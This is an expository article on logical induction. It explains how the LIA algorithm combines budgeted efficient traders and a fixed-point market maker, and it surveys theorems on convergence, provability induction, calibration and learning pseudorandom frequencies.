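TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders. There is no general method for telling whether a program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, such as n² + 5. On day n it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial gives. If the program has not written a valid strategy by then, the trader orders nothing that day. Every pair therefore defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list because the list pairs its program with every polynomial, including one that allows enough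 time.

There is also no general way to know in advance how much a trader might lose. So TradingFirm makes a copy of every trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^−(k+b), and trader k places no orders before day k. The combined order for day n is

the sum, over all k and b, of 2^−(k+b) × (the order of trader k, limited to a budget of b dollars).

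A copy with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b dollars, so it can cost the firm at most b × 2^−(k+b) dollars. These maximum losses add up to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the firm can never be more than $2 in debt in a plausible world, even though it contains infinitely many copies of infinitely many traders.

A program cannot add up infinitely many orders one by one, so TradingFirm reduces them to a finite sum. Only the first n traders are active on day n. For the kth trader, TradingFirm can calculate from the formulas an amount C that the trader cannot have lost by then. All copies with budgets above C place exactly the same order as the original trader, and their weights add up to 2^−(k+C), so TradingFirm combines them into a single term with that weight.

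The weights also determine how quickly a trader loses influence. Once a trader's losses reach $3 in some plausible world, its copies with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 have stopped trading, and the remaining copies have an eighth of the original total weight. Each further dollar of possible loss roughly halves the trader's influence on prices. Traders near the top of the list start with the most influence, much as simpler programs do in Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

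### The daily loop

With these parts, each day takes two steps:

1. TradingFirm takes the price lists of all earlier days and returns the combined order as a formula in today's prices.
2. MarketMaker takes this formula and the earlier price lists, and returns today's prices.

On day 1 there are no earlier prices, and the firm consists of copies of a single trader. Each day's prices become part of the input for the next day's calculation.

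Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process, so theorems affect prices by changing how much each trader can bet. LIA has no rule that sets the price of a proved sentence to $1. Once the process has released a sentence, buying it below $1 cannot lose money in any plausible world, so Budgeter never has to shrink an order that makes only such purchases. Traders who keep selling it below $1 lose money in every plausible world, and each of their copies eventually runs out of money.

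### Why no efficient trader exploits LIA

Suppose that some efficient trader did exploit LIA. Then:

1. The trader is somewhere on TradingFirm's list, for example at number 3. It cannot trade through the firm on days 1 and 2, but this changes its worth by only a finite amount. The version that starts on day 3 therefore exploits LIA too.
2. A trader that exploits a market has a limit on its losses. Suppose that this version always stays above −$5. Then Budgeter never changes the orders of its copy with a budget of $5, so the copy exploits LIA as well.
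3. The copy has a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256, and all other copies together lose at most $2. When the copy is worth $3,072, the firm is worth at least $12 − $2 = $10. The copy's possible worth has no upper limit, so neither does the firm's. The firm is also never more than $2 in debt, so it exploits LIA.
4. But MarketMaker has set the prices so that the firm's holdings are never worth more than $1 in any world. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits LIA.

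The same figures also limit how much the trader could win. The firm's worth stays below $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so this copy can never be worth more than 256 × $3 = $768. In general the limit is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 1,000 the limit has more than 300 digits, but the criterion only requires it to be finite.

Only the first step of the proof uses the fact that traders run in polynomial time, and that step needs only a program that can list the traders and run each with a time limit. The same construction therefore works for linear-time traders or any other class that a program can list in this way. It does not work for the class of all computable traders, because a program listing them would have to leave out every program that runs forever on some day, and no program can identify all of those.

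### What the proof constructs and what it searches for

The paper gives explicit formulas for LIA's budgeted orders and weights, and a program can write out the combined order for any day. For the prices, MarketMaker has to search, trying one list after another until it finds suitable ones, which Brouwer's theorem guarantees exist. This makes LIA computable, but the search is part of the reason nobody could run it on a realistic list of traders.

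The paper also leaves open the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries the fractions, so LIA has different versions, and both choices affect the prices. Suppose the only trader buys whichever of A and "not not A" is cheaper and sells the other. Any two equal prices are then a fixed point, so MarketMaker may price both sentences at 0 or both at 90 cents. Every version meets the criterion, but the early prices can differ widely between versions.

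### Forerunners of the method

Vovk (2007) traces the central argument to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*. Levin studied tests that measure how badly a series of outcomes fits a probability forecast. He showed that for any test of a certain continuous kind, some forecast passes whatever the outcome. These tests include a universal one, which takes every other test into account, much as TradingFirm does with every trader. Vovk points out in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that Levin's ideal forecasts are not computable, but that later versions are if they start from a computable betting strategy. Vovk's 2007 note uses a theorem closely related to Brouwer's to prove the general result, which covers far more than yes-or-no events.

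Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found the same device in 2004 while working on *calibration*, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other forecasts. Philip Dawid had shown that no forecaster who avoids randomness can achieve this for every sequence, because an event may happen exactly when its forecast is below 50%. Kakade and Foster proved that such a forecaster can still pass a slightly weaker test, in which a forecast's weight falls gradually with its distance from 30% instead of dropping to zero at a sharp boundary. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) credits Vovk and his co-authors with an independent proof. On Dawid's sequence, the defensive forecasts approach 50%, and nobody who sees them with only limited precision can tell that they are miscalibrated. LIA makes the same compromise by requiring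 orders to be continuous.

Forecasting procedures of this kind also remain calibrated even if people read the forecast before choosing their actions. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) calls such procedures "leaky". LIA needs a similar property because its traders respond to the current day's prices.

Finding good forecasts may be hard even with a cleverer search. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that an efficient algorithm for the weaker kind of calibration would also give an efficient way to approximate Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist. The result concerns forecasts of events with many possible outcomes and does not apply directly to LIA. For a single yes-or-no event, the search is easy. Vovk and colleagues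 ran a defensive forecaster on 1,000 random bits, halving the range of possible forecasts ten times for each bit. Its forecasts almost matched those of a standard rule based on the frequency of ones so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, its forecasts fell fairly quickly. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, present defensive forecasting as a simple and underappreciated way to make predictions by correcting past mistakes.

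The idea of learning through a market comes from a separate source, *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012). The paper analyses traders who each bet the fraction of their wealth that, given their beliefs, makes it grow fastest in the long run. Their orders balance at a price equal to the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose one trader gives an event a probability of 80% and owns two thirds of the money, and another gives it 30% and owns one third. The price is then 63.3 cents, as in the example above. If the event happens, the first trader's share of the money rises to 84%, and the next price for an event of the same kind is 72 cents. If it doesn't happen, that share falls to 36% and the next price is 48 cents. Bayes' theorem gives the same shares if each trader's share of the wealth is treated as the probability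 that the trader is right.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a limit on the market's errors. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. However many events there are, the market's total score is at most ln(1/w) worse than any trader's, where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, this limit is about 4.6.

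Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending this work to every sentence of a formal language. The extension loses some of the original's precision. In the 2012 market, every bet pays out before the next one, and wealth moves to the better forecaster after every event. Many of LIA's bets never pay out, and LIA never raises the weights of successful traders. In the small two-trader market, the price stayed at 63.3 cents for eight days before the losing trader's money ran short.

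## Learning which statements are true before they are proved

Garrabrant and colleagues use only the logical induction criterion to prove their theorems about how a logical inductor learns, so the theorems hold for every market that meets the criterion and do not depend on LIA's budgets and weights. Most of the proofs show that if the prices had some flaw forever, or kept returning to it, an efficient trader could profit whenever the flaw appeared without ever risking more than a fixed sum. This trader would exploit the market, which the criterion rules out, so the flaw must disappear.

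The proof only has to show that a suitable trader exists, so the trader's program may contain facts that nobody could find out, such as the size of the flaw or the best day to start trading. From here on, the theory is PA or another consistent theory, and the deductive process eventually excludes every world inconsistent with it.

### Prices settle down

The simplest result is *convergence*. For every sentence A, the prices P₁(A), P₂(A), P₃(A), … approach a single value, the *limit price* P∞(A).

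If they did not, there would be some price p and some margin ε such that the price of A falls below p − ε infinitely often and also rises above p + ε infinitely often. As in the earlier example of a price that swings between 40 and 60 cents, a trader who never holds more than one share could then profit forever. To keep its orders continuous, the trader phases them in. If p is 50 cents, ε is 10 cents and the trader already holds h shares, it orders

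(1 − h) × buy − h × sell

shares. Here "buy" rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and "sell" rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60 cents. At 42.5 cents, for instance, a trader with no shares buys half a share. The formula keeps h between 0 and 1. The trader pays at most 45 cents a share and sells for at least 55, so it makes at least 10 cents on every full swing and never has more than 45 cents at risk. It does not need to predict when the price will turn, because it only reacts to the current price.

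A price that converges can still swing any finite number of times first. The price of a conjecture could stay at 2 cents for a thousand years, then jump to $1 when a proof is found.

### The limit prices obey the laws of probability

The second result, *limit coherence*, is that the limit prices are coherent. By a theorem of Gaifman's, this requires only three things:

- If the theory proves A, then P∞(A) = 1.
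- If the theory refutes A, then P∞(A) = 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B).

Suppose the limit price of some theorem were 90 cents. From some day on, the price would stay below 95 cents and the theorem would be true in every plausible world. A trader who bought one share a day from then on would gain at least 5 cents a day without risk. If a refutable sentence had a limit price above zero, a trader could profit in the same way by selling it.

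For the third condition, suppose that A and B cannot both be true and that their prices settle at 30 and 20 cents, while "A or B" settles at 60 cents. A trader sells a share of "A or B" and buys one share each of A and B, which leaves it with 10 cents. If A or B is true, the trader owes $1 and collects $1, and if neither is true, it owes and collects nothing. It can repeat this every day. If "A or B" costs 40 cents instead, the trader makes the opposite trades.

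The other laws of probability follow from these three. For example, A and "not A" exclude each other and "A or not A" is a theorem, so their limit prices add up to 1. If A implies B, then A and "not B" exclude each other, so P∞(A) + P∞(not B) is at most 1, and therefore P∞(A) ≤ P∞(B). This last rule is the one that ruled out uncertainty about a digit of pi. A logical inductor satisfies it exactly only in the limit, when no such uncertainty remains.

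For an independent sentence and its negation, the result depends on valuing shares by what they pay in plausible worlds. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would merely predict whether a sentence is provable. Shares in an independent sentence and in its negation would then both be worthless, because neither can be proved.

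Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Demski's 2012 algorithm already had this property. The proof also shows how little this property requires of a reasoner at any given time. Its traders make their first trade only after the deductive process establishes the relevant fact, so they cannot profit from any mistake the reasoner corrects by then.

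### Betting before the proof arrives

*Provability induction* is about the time before the proof. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. Then

Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences, the corresponding prices approach 0.

The theorem holds however long the proofs are. Suppose the deductive process needs 1 day to prove the first sentence, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third, and so on. By day 20 it has proved only two sentences, and it will not prove the 20th for about another 10¹⁹ days. Even so, for large enough n, the reasoner's price for the nth sentence is close to $1 on day n.

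To see why, suppose that the price of Aₙ on day n is below 80 cents for infinitely many n. Consider a trader who does the following:

1. It waits for a day n on which Aₙ costs less than 80 cents, and buys one share.
2. It holds the share until the deductive process has made it worth $1 in every plausible world.
3. It starts again.

The trader gains more than 20 cents each time and never has more than 80 cents at risk. If every sentence is too cheap on its day, the trader might buy the second sentence on day 2 and wait until day 10 for its proof, then buy the 10th sentence and wait until day 1,000,000,000. The proof after that would arrive on a day whose number has a billion digits. But every wait ends, and there is always another cheap sentence to buy, so the trader's winnings grow without limit and it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to keep the proof simple,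 and note that a cleverer one could profit faster.

The price can therefore be below 80 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other price below $1, such as 99 cents, so Pₙ(Aₙ) must approach 1. It also covers rare mistakes, because if the price were too low only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the trader would still have infinitely many opportunities to profit.

The formal version of the trader buys fractions of shares so that its orders are continuous, and its shares in unproved statements never add up to more than one. It also has to check which of these statements have since been proved. Running the deductive process may take too long for an efficient program, so the trader limits the number of steps it spends on each check. It treats a statement as unproved until a check succeeds, so it may detect a proof late but never treats a statement as proved before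 it is.

### Sentences that are easy to write and hard to prove

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the theory cannot prove this in general. Let Aₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each Aₙ is provable, since one can run the program on input n and turn the record of the run into a proof, though the run may take longer than the age of the universe. Writing down Aₙ only requires inserting n into a fixed sentence about the program, so the sequence is efficiently computable, and the price of Aₙ on day n approaches $1. If the proof of Aₙ arrives on day f(n), the reasoner is f(n) − n days ahead of it, and this lead can grow as fast as one likes.

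The proofs can be this long because the trader never has to produce one. It only has to write down each sentence to buy it, then wait for the deductive process to settle it. The trader also needs no reason to think that all its sentences are theorems. Other efficient traders buy "prg(n) is 0" or "prg(n) is 7" every day, and some of them lose money. The criterion applies to every efficient trader, including the one whose sentences happen to be provable.

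The general claim that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input is a single sentence that the theory cannot prove. Its limit price is below $1, even though the prices of its instances approach $1.

The 2017 version of the paper applies the theorem to the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But if an efficient program lists programs, each with an input on which it does stop, then the price on day n of "the nth program stops" approaches $1 as n grows. The theorem applies because each of these statements can be proved by running the program until it stops. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this result is easy to achieve on its own, since a reasoner who believed every statement would do as well.

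Telling these programs apart from ones that run forever is the hard part, because the theory may be unable to prove that a program runs forever. But given a list of programs that never stop and any computable function f, however fast it grows, the sentence "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" is false, and one can refute it by running the program for that many steps. The sentence is also easy to write down, since it can contain the definition of f and no one has to calculate f(n). By provability induction, its price on day n approaches 0. The reasoner may never rule out that such a program will eventually stop, but it learns not to expect the nth program to stop within f(n) steps, for any computable f.

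*Math for AI safety* describes a related use for such prices. Suppose two programs play a game in which each can read the other's code, and one cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A time-limited proof search either succeeds or fails, but a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. The price of "the opponent cooperates" would provide that confidence.

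### Ramanujan and Hardy

Garrabrant and colleagues compare provability induction to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan, who often stated results without rigorous proof, stands for the efficient program that lists theorems. Hardy, who insisted on proofs, stands for the reasoner who checks them slowly. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he begins to trust new ones, even if he is far from being able to prove them.

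In this story, Hardy trusts Ramanujan because of his track record. He need not understand why a new claim is true or how Ramanujan found it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this inductive approach with its own, which is to estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments about that quantity. It builds on a 2022 proposal by Christiano and colleagues to presume that two expressions are independent until somebody gives an argument that they are not. The contrast is fair, since a price of 99 cents on Ramanujan's next claim need not reflect any argument about the claim itself. However, the paper describes a logical inductor as giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, which is not quite how LIA works. LIA never raises a trader's weight and only stops traders who lose too much.

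A track record can also mislead. Suppose Ramanujan's first million claims are theorems and all later ones are refutable. The reasoner may well trust him for some time after the millionth claim, and the criterion allows this because traders can gain only a finite amount from the mistake. But provability induction applies to the later claims as a sequence of their own, so their prices must approach 0.

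### What "in a timely manner" means

Provability induction is one of several theorems that compare the price of the nth sentence on day n with the right value. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and p₁, p₂, p₃, … an efficiently computable sequence of fractions between 0 and 1. A market assigns these probabilities to the sentences *in a timely manner* if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

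|Pₙ(Aₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

For a sequence of theorems, every pₙ is 1. If ε is 0.01, the price of the nth sentence on day n is more than 99 cents for every day after N. The definition does not limit N, so "timely" means early compared with the proofs, and the learning may take an extremely long time.

The definition uses only the diagonal of the reasoner's spreadsheet, where the row for the nth sentence meets the column for day n. This seems arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason why the reasoner should have until day 1,000 to form a view of the 1,000th sentence.

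The reasoner learns faster than this. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, other efficient programs can list only the even-numbered ones or only the odd-numbered ones. Provability induction applies to both lists, so the reasoner comes to give high prices to two new sentences a day, and on day 1,000 it has reached the 2,000th. Another program can list only the sentences whose numbers are squares, which takes the reasoner to sentence 1,000,000 on day 1,000. The same method works for any polynomial, though a faster list may have a larger N.

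The number 2ⁿ has only n + 1 binary digits, so an efficient program can write "prg(2ⁿ) is 0, 1 or 2" on day n. For large enough n, the reasoner assigns this sentence an accurate probability that same day, even though the inputs to prg grow exponentially.

The diagonal could also be misleading if a price were right on day n and wrong the day after. *Persistence of knowledge* rules this out. If the gap between the limit price of Aₙ and pₙ approaches 0 as n grows, then so does the largest value of |Pₘ(Aₙ) − pₙ| over all days m ≥ n. Suppose that infinitely many theorems Aₙ on a list each fell to 70 cents at some point after day n. Their prices would have to recover, because the limit price of a theorem is $1. A trader could profit by buying each theorem while its price is low and selling after it recovers.

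A third theorem, *preemptive learning*, covers sequences for which no efficient program can list the right values. For example, each sentence might claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, with the digit's position given by the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than any exponential. Each sentence is either provable or refutable, but if nobody can efficiently predict these digits, provability induction does not constrain the sentences' prices.

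Preemptive learning compares the price on day n with prices that come later:

lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ) = lim inf (highest price of Aₙ on day n or later).

Here "lim inf" means the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. Suppose every sentence on the list reaches a price of at least 50 cents on its own day or later. Then the sentences' prices on their own days cannot keep falling to 30 cents, because a trader could buy at 30 cents and sell at 50. The trader doesn't need a proof to profit, because it can sell the shares back to the reasoner. A symmetric theorem applies to falling prices.

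If the reasoner will eventually assign each of the claims about pi a probability of 10% for a long time before its digit is known, then it learns to assign 10% to the nth claim by day n. Whether it ever settles on 10% depends on how it treats sequences that look random.

### Statements that constrain each other

The reasoner learns that the program from the earlier example always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but it may be unable to tell which. If the sentences "prg(n) is 0", "prg(n) is 1" and "prg(n) is 2" cost 50, 40 and 30 cents on day n, no single price is obviously wrong. But the prices add up to 120 cents, and they should add up to 100 because exactly one of the sentences is true.

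Suppose the theory proves that exactly one of three sentences is true, but their prices add up to $1.20. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Once the deductive process establishes that exactly one is true, the trader owes $1 and has made 20 cents. Until then, some plausible worlds may make all three true, in which case the trader would owe $3, so it limits how many such bets it has open at once. If the prices add up to less than $1, the trader buys one share of each instead. The same argument works for any fixed number of efficiently computable sequences of sentences, provided that the theory proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true. The prices of the nth sentences on day n then approach a sum of 1.

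A logical inductor also learns to make the prices of the ten possible values of a digit of pi add up to about $1 well before anybody computes the digit. The simple method prices each value at one half.

Many other logical relations can be written as sums. An *affine combination* is a number plus multiples of sentences, such as 1 − A − B. Its value in a world is calculated like a trade's, and its value on a given day uses that day's prices instead of truth values. The table gives examples.

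| Relation | True in every consistent world | What the prices on day n approach |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B | B − A ≥ 0 | price of B at least the price of A |
| A and B exclude each other | 1 − A − B ≥ 0 | prices add up to at most 1 |
| Exactly one of A, B and C is true | A + B + C − 1 = 0 | prices add up to 1 |
| Exactly three of seven sentences are true | sum of the seven − 3 = 0 | prices add up to 3 |

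*Affine provability induction* covers all these cases. Suppose an efficient program lists affine combinations whose values are at least b in every world consistent with the theory. Then their values at the prices on day n are also at least b, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The multiples can vary continuously with the prices, but their total size must stay below a fixed bound, because large multiples can magnify tiny price errors. With 2ⁿ shares of a sentence, for example, a price error of 2⁻ⁿ dollars would change the total by a dollar.

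For instance, suppose a second program, helper, sometimes reports an error, and prg(n) is 0 whenever helper(n) reports one. Even if the reasoner can't run either program in time, it learns to assign "prg(n) is 0" at least as high a probability as "helper(n) reports an error".

*Affine coherence* adds the limit prices to this picture. For any efficiently computable sequence of bounded combinations Cₙ,

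lim inf (lowest value of Cₙ in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Cₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Cₙ),

and the same holds in reverse for the highest values. The first inequality holds because the limit prices are a weighted average over the consistent worlds. The second means that the prices on day n respect any lower bound that the limit prices respect. Suppose that every sentence on a list is independent, so that it is true in some consistent worlds and false in others. The truth values then allow any price between 0 and $1. But if all the limit prices lie between 30 and 40 cents, the prices on day n must also approach that range.

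These theorems constrain the combination as a whole, not each sentence in it. If exactly three of seven sentences are true, the reasoner could price each at three sevenths of a dollar, or about 43 cents. When one is refuted, its price falls towards zero and the combined price of the others must rise to make up the difference. Another may rise in price because it probably follows from a sentence the reasoner already considers likely. Garrabrant and colleagues describe each day's prices as the result of many such constraints acting together.

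In an earlier paper, Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein and others proposed a weaker standard called *inductive coherence*. It requires the price of a contradiction to approach 0 and the sum of the prices of three exclusive and exhaustive sentences to approach 1. It also requires the price of the nth sentence on day n to converge whenever each sentence in a sequence implies the next. Every logical inductor meets this standard.

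### What this means for Goldbach's conjecture

Mathematicians usually want to know about a single statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The convergence theorem guarantees that the conjecture's price approaches a limit, and the limit coherence theorem guarantees that this limit is $1 if the theory proves the conjecture and $0 if the theory refutes it. Neither theorem determines the price on any particular day.

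If Goldbach's conjecture is provable, provability induction applies to it, because a program can efficiently list the same sentence every day. But the theorem guarantees only that the price eventually approaches $1, which might happen after a proof is found.

The prices of individual cases, such as "4 is the sum of two primes" and "6 is the sum of two primes", also put an upper limit on the conjecture's price. The conjecture implies every case, so its price should not be much higher than that of any case. If the conjecture is true, each case is a theorem and the prices of the cases approach $1, so this limit eventually has no effect. The cases give no corresponding lower limit, because the conjecture might be true but unprovable.

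The theorems also do not settle how much more likely the twin prime conjecture became after Zhang's proof in 2014. Different logical inductors could assign the conjecture different prices both before and after the proof, because the criterion allows any prices on a finite number of days.

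## Statements that look random: frequencies and calibration

Provability induction doesn't determine what probability a logical inductor assigns to the claim that digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Ackermann function, Ack, starts with adding one and builds each new operation by repeating the previous one, which gives addition, multiplication, powers, towers of powers and so on. In its usual form, Ack(n,n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3. For n = 4, it has more digits than the visible universe has atoms.

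Each claim is either true or false, but no efficient rule seems to predict which, so the sensible price is 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns this price if the digits really are hard to predict.

The digits have to be this remote for the example to work. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so for large enough n, the reasoner prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" close to $1 or $0 by day n.

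### Random to whom?

A short program generates the digits of pi, so they can look random only to a reasoner who lacks the time to run it. The definition of "random" therefore has to refer to a particular reasoner. It uses *weightings*, which are rules for sampling from a sequence of sentences. A weighting gives the nth sentence a number wₙ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes the sentence in the sample, 0 leaves it out, and a fraction includes it in part. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the sample grows without limit.

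The formula for wₙ has the same restrictions as a trader's orders, so it can depend on the prices, but only continuously. For example, one weighting picks out every second sentence. Another picks out sentences priced above 50 cents on their own day, with the weight rising from 0 to 1 between 50 and 51 cents.

Now let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the theory proves or refutes. Let tₙ be 1 if Aₙ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p, relative to a given market, if every such weighting satisfies

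(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞.

If a sequence is pseudorandom relative to a market, no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select a sample in which truths are more or less common than in the whole sequence. If a reasoner is fast enough to compute each digit by its day, its high prices show which digits are 7s, and a rule can select exactly those. The same digits may still be pseudorandom relative to a slower reasoner.

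The theorem, called *learning pseudorandom frequencies*, is that if the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p relative to a logical inductor, then

Pₙ(Aₙ) → p as n → ∞.

If the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom with a frequency of 10%, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. That sentence's price moves to $1 or $0 later, when the reasoner can determine the digit.

Nobody has proved that these digits are pseudorandom, or even that a tenth of all the digits of pi are 7s. The theorem does not rely on any facts about pi, so if 7s made up 12% of the Ackermann digits and the digits otherwise looked random, the price would approach 12 cents. If an efficient program could predict some of the digits, the theorem would not apply, and traders could use the program to profit until the prices reflected its predictions.

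### Buying 7s at a discount

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that the frequency is 10% but the price of the nth sentence on day n falls below 6 cents infinitely often. Consider a trader with two rules:

- It starts buying when the price drops below 8 cents, and it wants a full share at 6 cents or less.
- It never holds more than one share in total of sentences that are still unsettled.

As in the proof of provability induction, the trader uses quick checks to detect settled sentences. The deductive process eventually settles every sentence, which frees the trader to buy again. Cheap sentences keep appearing, so its purchases add up to infinity.

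The amounts the trader buys are numbers between 0 and 1 that an efficient program computes from the prices, so they are a weighting. By the definition of pseudorandomness, about 10% of the trader's shares must therefore turn out to be worth $1. This fraction cannot stay well below 10% in the long run, because a rule that picked out true sentences that rarely would show that the sequence was not pseudorandom.

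From some day on, the shares bought so far are worth at least 9 cents each on average, once they are all settled, and the trader paid at most 8 cents for each. At most one share is unsettled at any time, so in every plausible world the trader is worth at least

(1 cent × shares bought) − $1.

This is $999 after 100,000 shares, and it grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the price were too high infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market in the same way by selling. For a sequence of theorems, the frequency is 1 in every sample, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive provability induction from this special case.

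### Right prices and a terrible record

We can also group sentences by price and check whether the prices are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the sentences priced at 80 cents should be true. Even a good reasoner can fail this test badly.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth cluster state that digit number Ack(k,k) of pi is even, so they are all true or all false. A reasoner who cannot predict the digit should price each of them at 50 cents. Suppose the clusters happen to alternate:

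| Cluster | Sentences in it | All of them are | True sentences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 (91%) |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 101 of 1,111 (9%) |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 10,101 of 11,111 (91%) |

The latest cluster always contains more than 90% of all the sentences so far, so the running frequency of true sentences is above 90% at the end of each true cluster and below 10% at the end of each false one, whatever the digits are. A reasoner who correctly gave every sentence a probability of 50% looks calibrated only on the rare days when the frequency passes through 50%.

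Judging each probability conditionally on how the earlier sentences turned out would help with clusters, since the rest of a cluster is predictable after its first sentence, but it doesn't directly give the unconditional probability of the nth sentence, which is usually what we want. Because the reasoner doesn't yet know how the earlier sentences turned out, it would have to combine the conditional probabilities for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories, and exponentially many small errors would make the result useless.

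### What a logical inductor's record must look like

*Recurring calibration* is the part of the requirement that survives. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory proves or refutes, and look only at those whose price on their own day lies between a and b, for example between 79 and 81 cents. (As usual, a sentence counts in part when its price is near the edge of the range.) Provided that there are infinitely many of them, in the sense that their weights add up to infinity, there are two cases:

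- If the frequency of truth among these sentences converges, it converges to a value between a and b.
- If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to some value between a and b, or comes arbitrarily close to it again and again.

The clusters fall under the second case, which allows the record to look terrible for ever longer periods in between.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has assigned a probability of 80% to 100 sentences, and only 60 of them are true. It can then assign 80% to 100 theorems it has already proved. Now 160 of the 200 sentences are true, which is 80%, but its judgment of the first hundred is as poor as before and its probabilities for the second hundred are deliberately wrong. Even a reasoner that isn't faking can be calibrated without having learned anything about the sequence, for example by assigning 50% to every sentence when the sentences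 alternate between true and false.

What gives these reasoners away is a biased sample. If an efficient rule can pick out the proved theorems, it finds a group of sentences that are all true and cost 20 cents too little. *Recurring unbiasedness* covers every such rule. For any weighting of the permitted kind, the average error in the sample up to day n is

(w₁(P₁(A₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(Aₙ) − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

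If this average converges, it converges to 0. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, but there can be long stretches of large error. Recurring calibration follows when the weighting picks out the prices between a and b. The theorem does not assume that the sentences look random.

*Unbiasedness from feedback* rules out those stretches for samples in which the reasoner could have learned each outcome before the next sentence came up. Suppose the weighting is zero except on days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, and this list is reasonably quick to compute. Suppose also that a program can determine whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1). Then the average error converges to 0.

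Samples from the clusters can meet this condition only if they are extremely sparse. After taking a sentence from one cluster, the rule must skip a great many clusters until there has been time to compute a digit of pi at an Ackermann position. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this may be the best possible, since any price on such sequences may be pure guesswork.

The clusters are not pseudorandom by the first definition, because the frequency of true sentences never settles. A weaker definition considers only *patient* weightings, whose total weight between day n and a later day f(n) never exceeds some fixed amount. If f(n) is 10n, for example, a patient weighting can put only a limited weight on any one cluster, however many sentences it contains, so a long cluster no longer outweighs all the earlier ones. If the parities of the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom by this definition,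 the price of the nth cluster sentence on day n still approaches 50 cents.

This stronger theorem, *learning varied pseudorandom frequencies*, also lets the frequency change from sentence to sentence. Suppose a slow program outputs 2 on 60% of the inputs for which a fast helper program outputs 17, and on 20% of the others, with no further pattern that an efficient rule could find. The reasoner then learns, in effect, to run the helper and assign "the slow program outputs 2" a probability of about 60% if the helper outputs 17 and about 20% otherwise.

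### The Benford test

Garrabrant worked on random-looking sentences before he and his co-authors found the logical induction criterion. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for any method of assigning probabilities quickly. The standard uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where each added arrow stands for repeating the previous operation. One arrow gives 3³ = 27, two give 3²⁷, which is about 7.6 trillion, and three give an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number.

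The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are all powers of 3. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so a fraction log₁₀(2) of them, or about 30.1%, start with a 1. A method passes the *Benford test* if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches this value as n grows. An earlier forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test*, used Ackermann numbers instead, but some of those are powers of 10, which always start with a 1.

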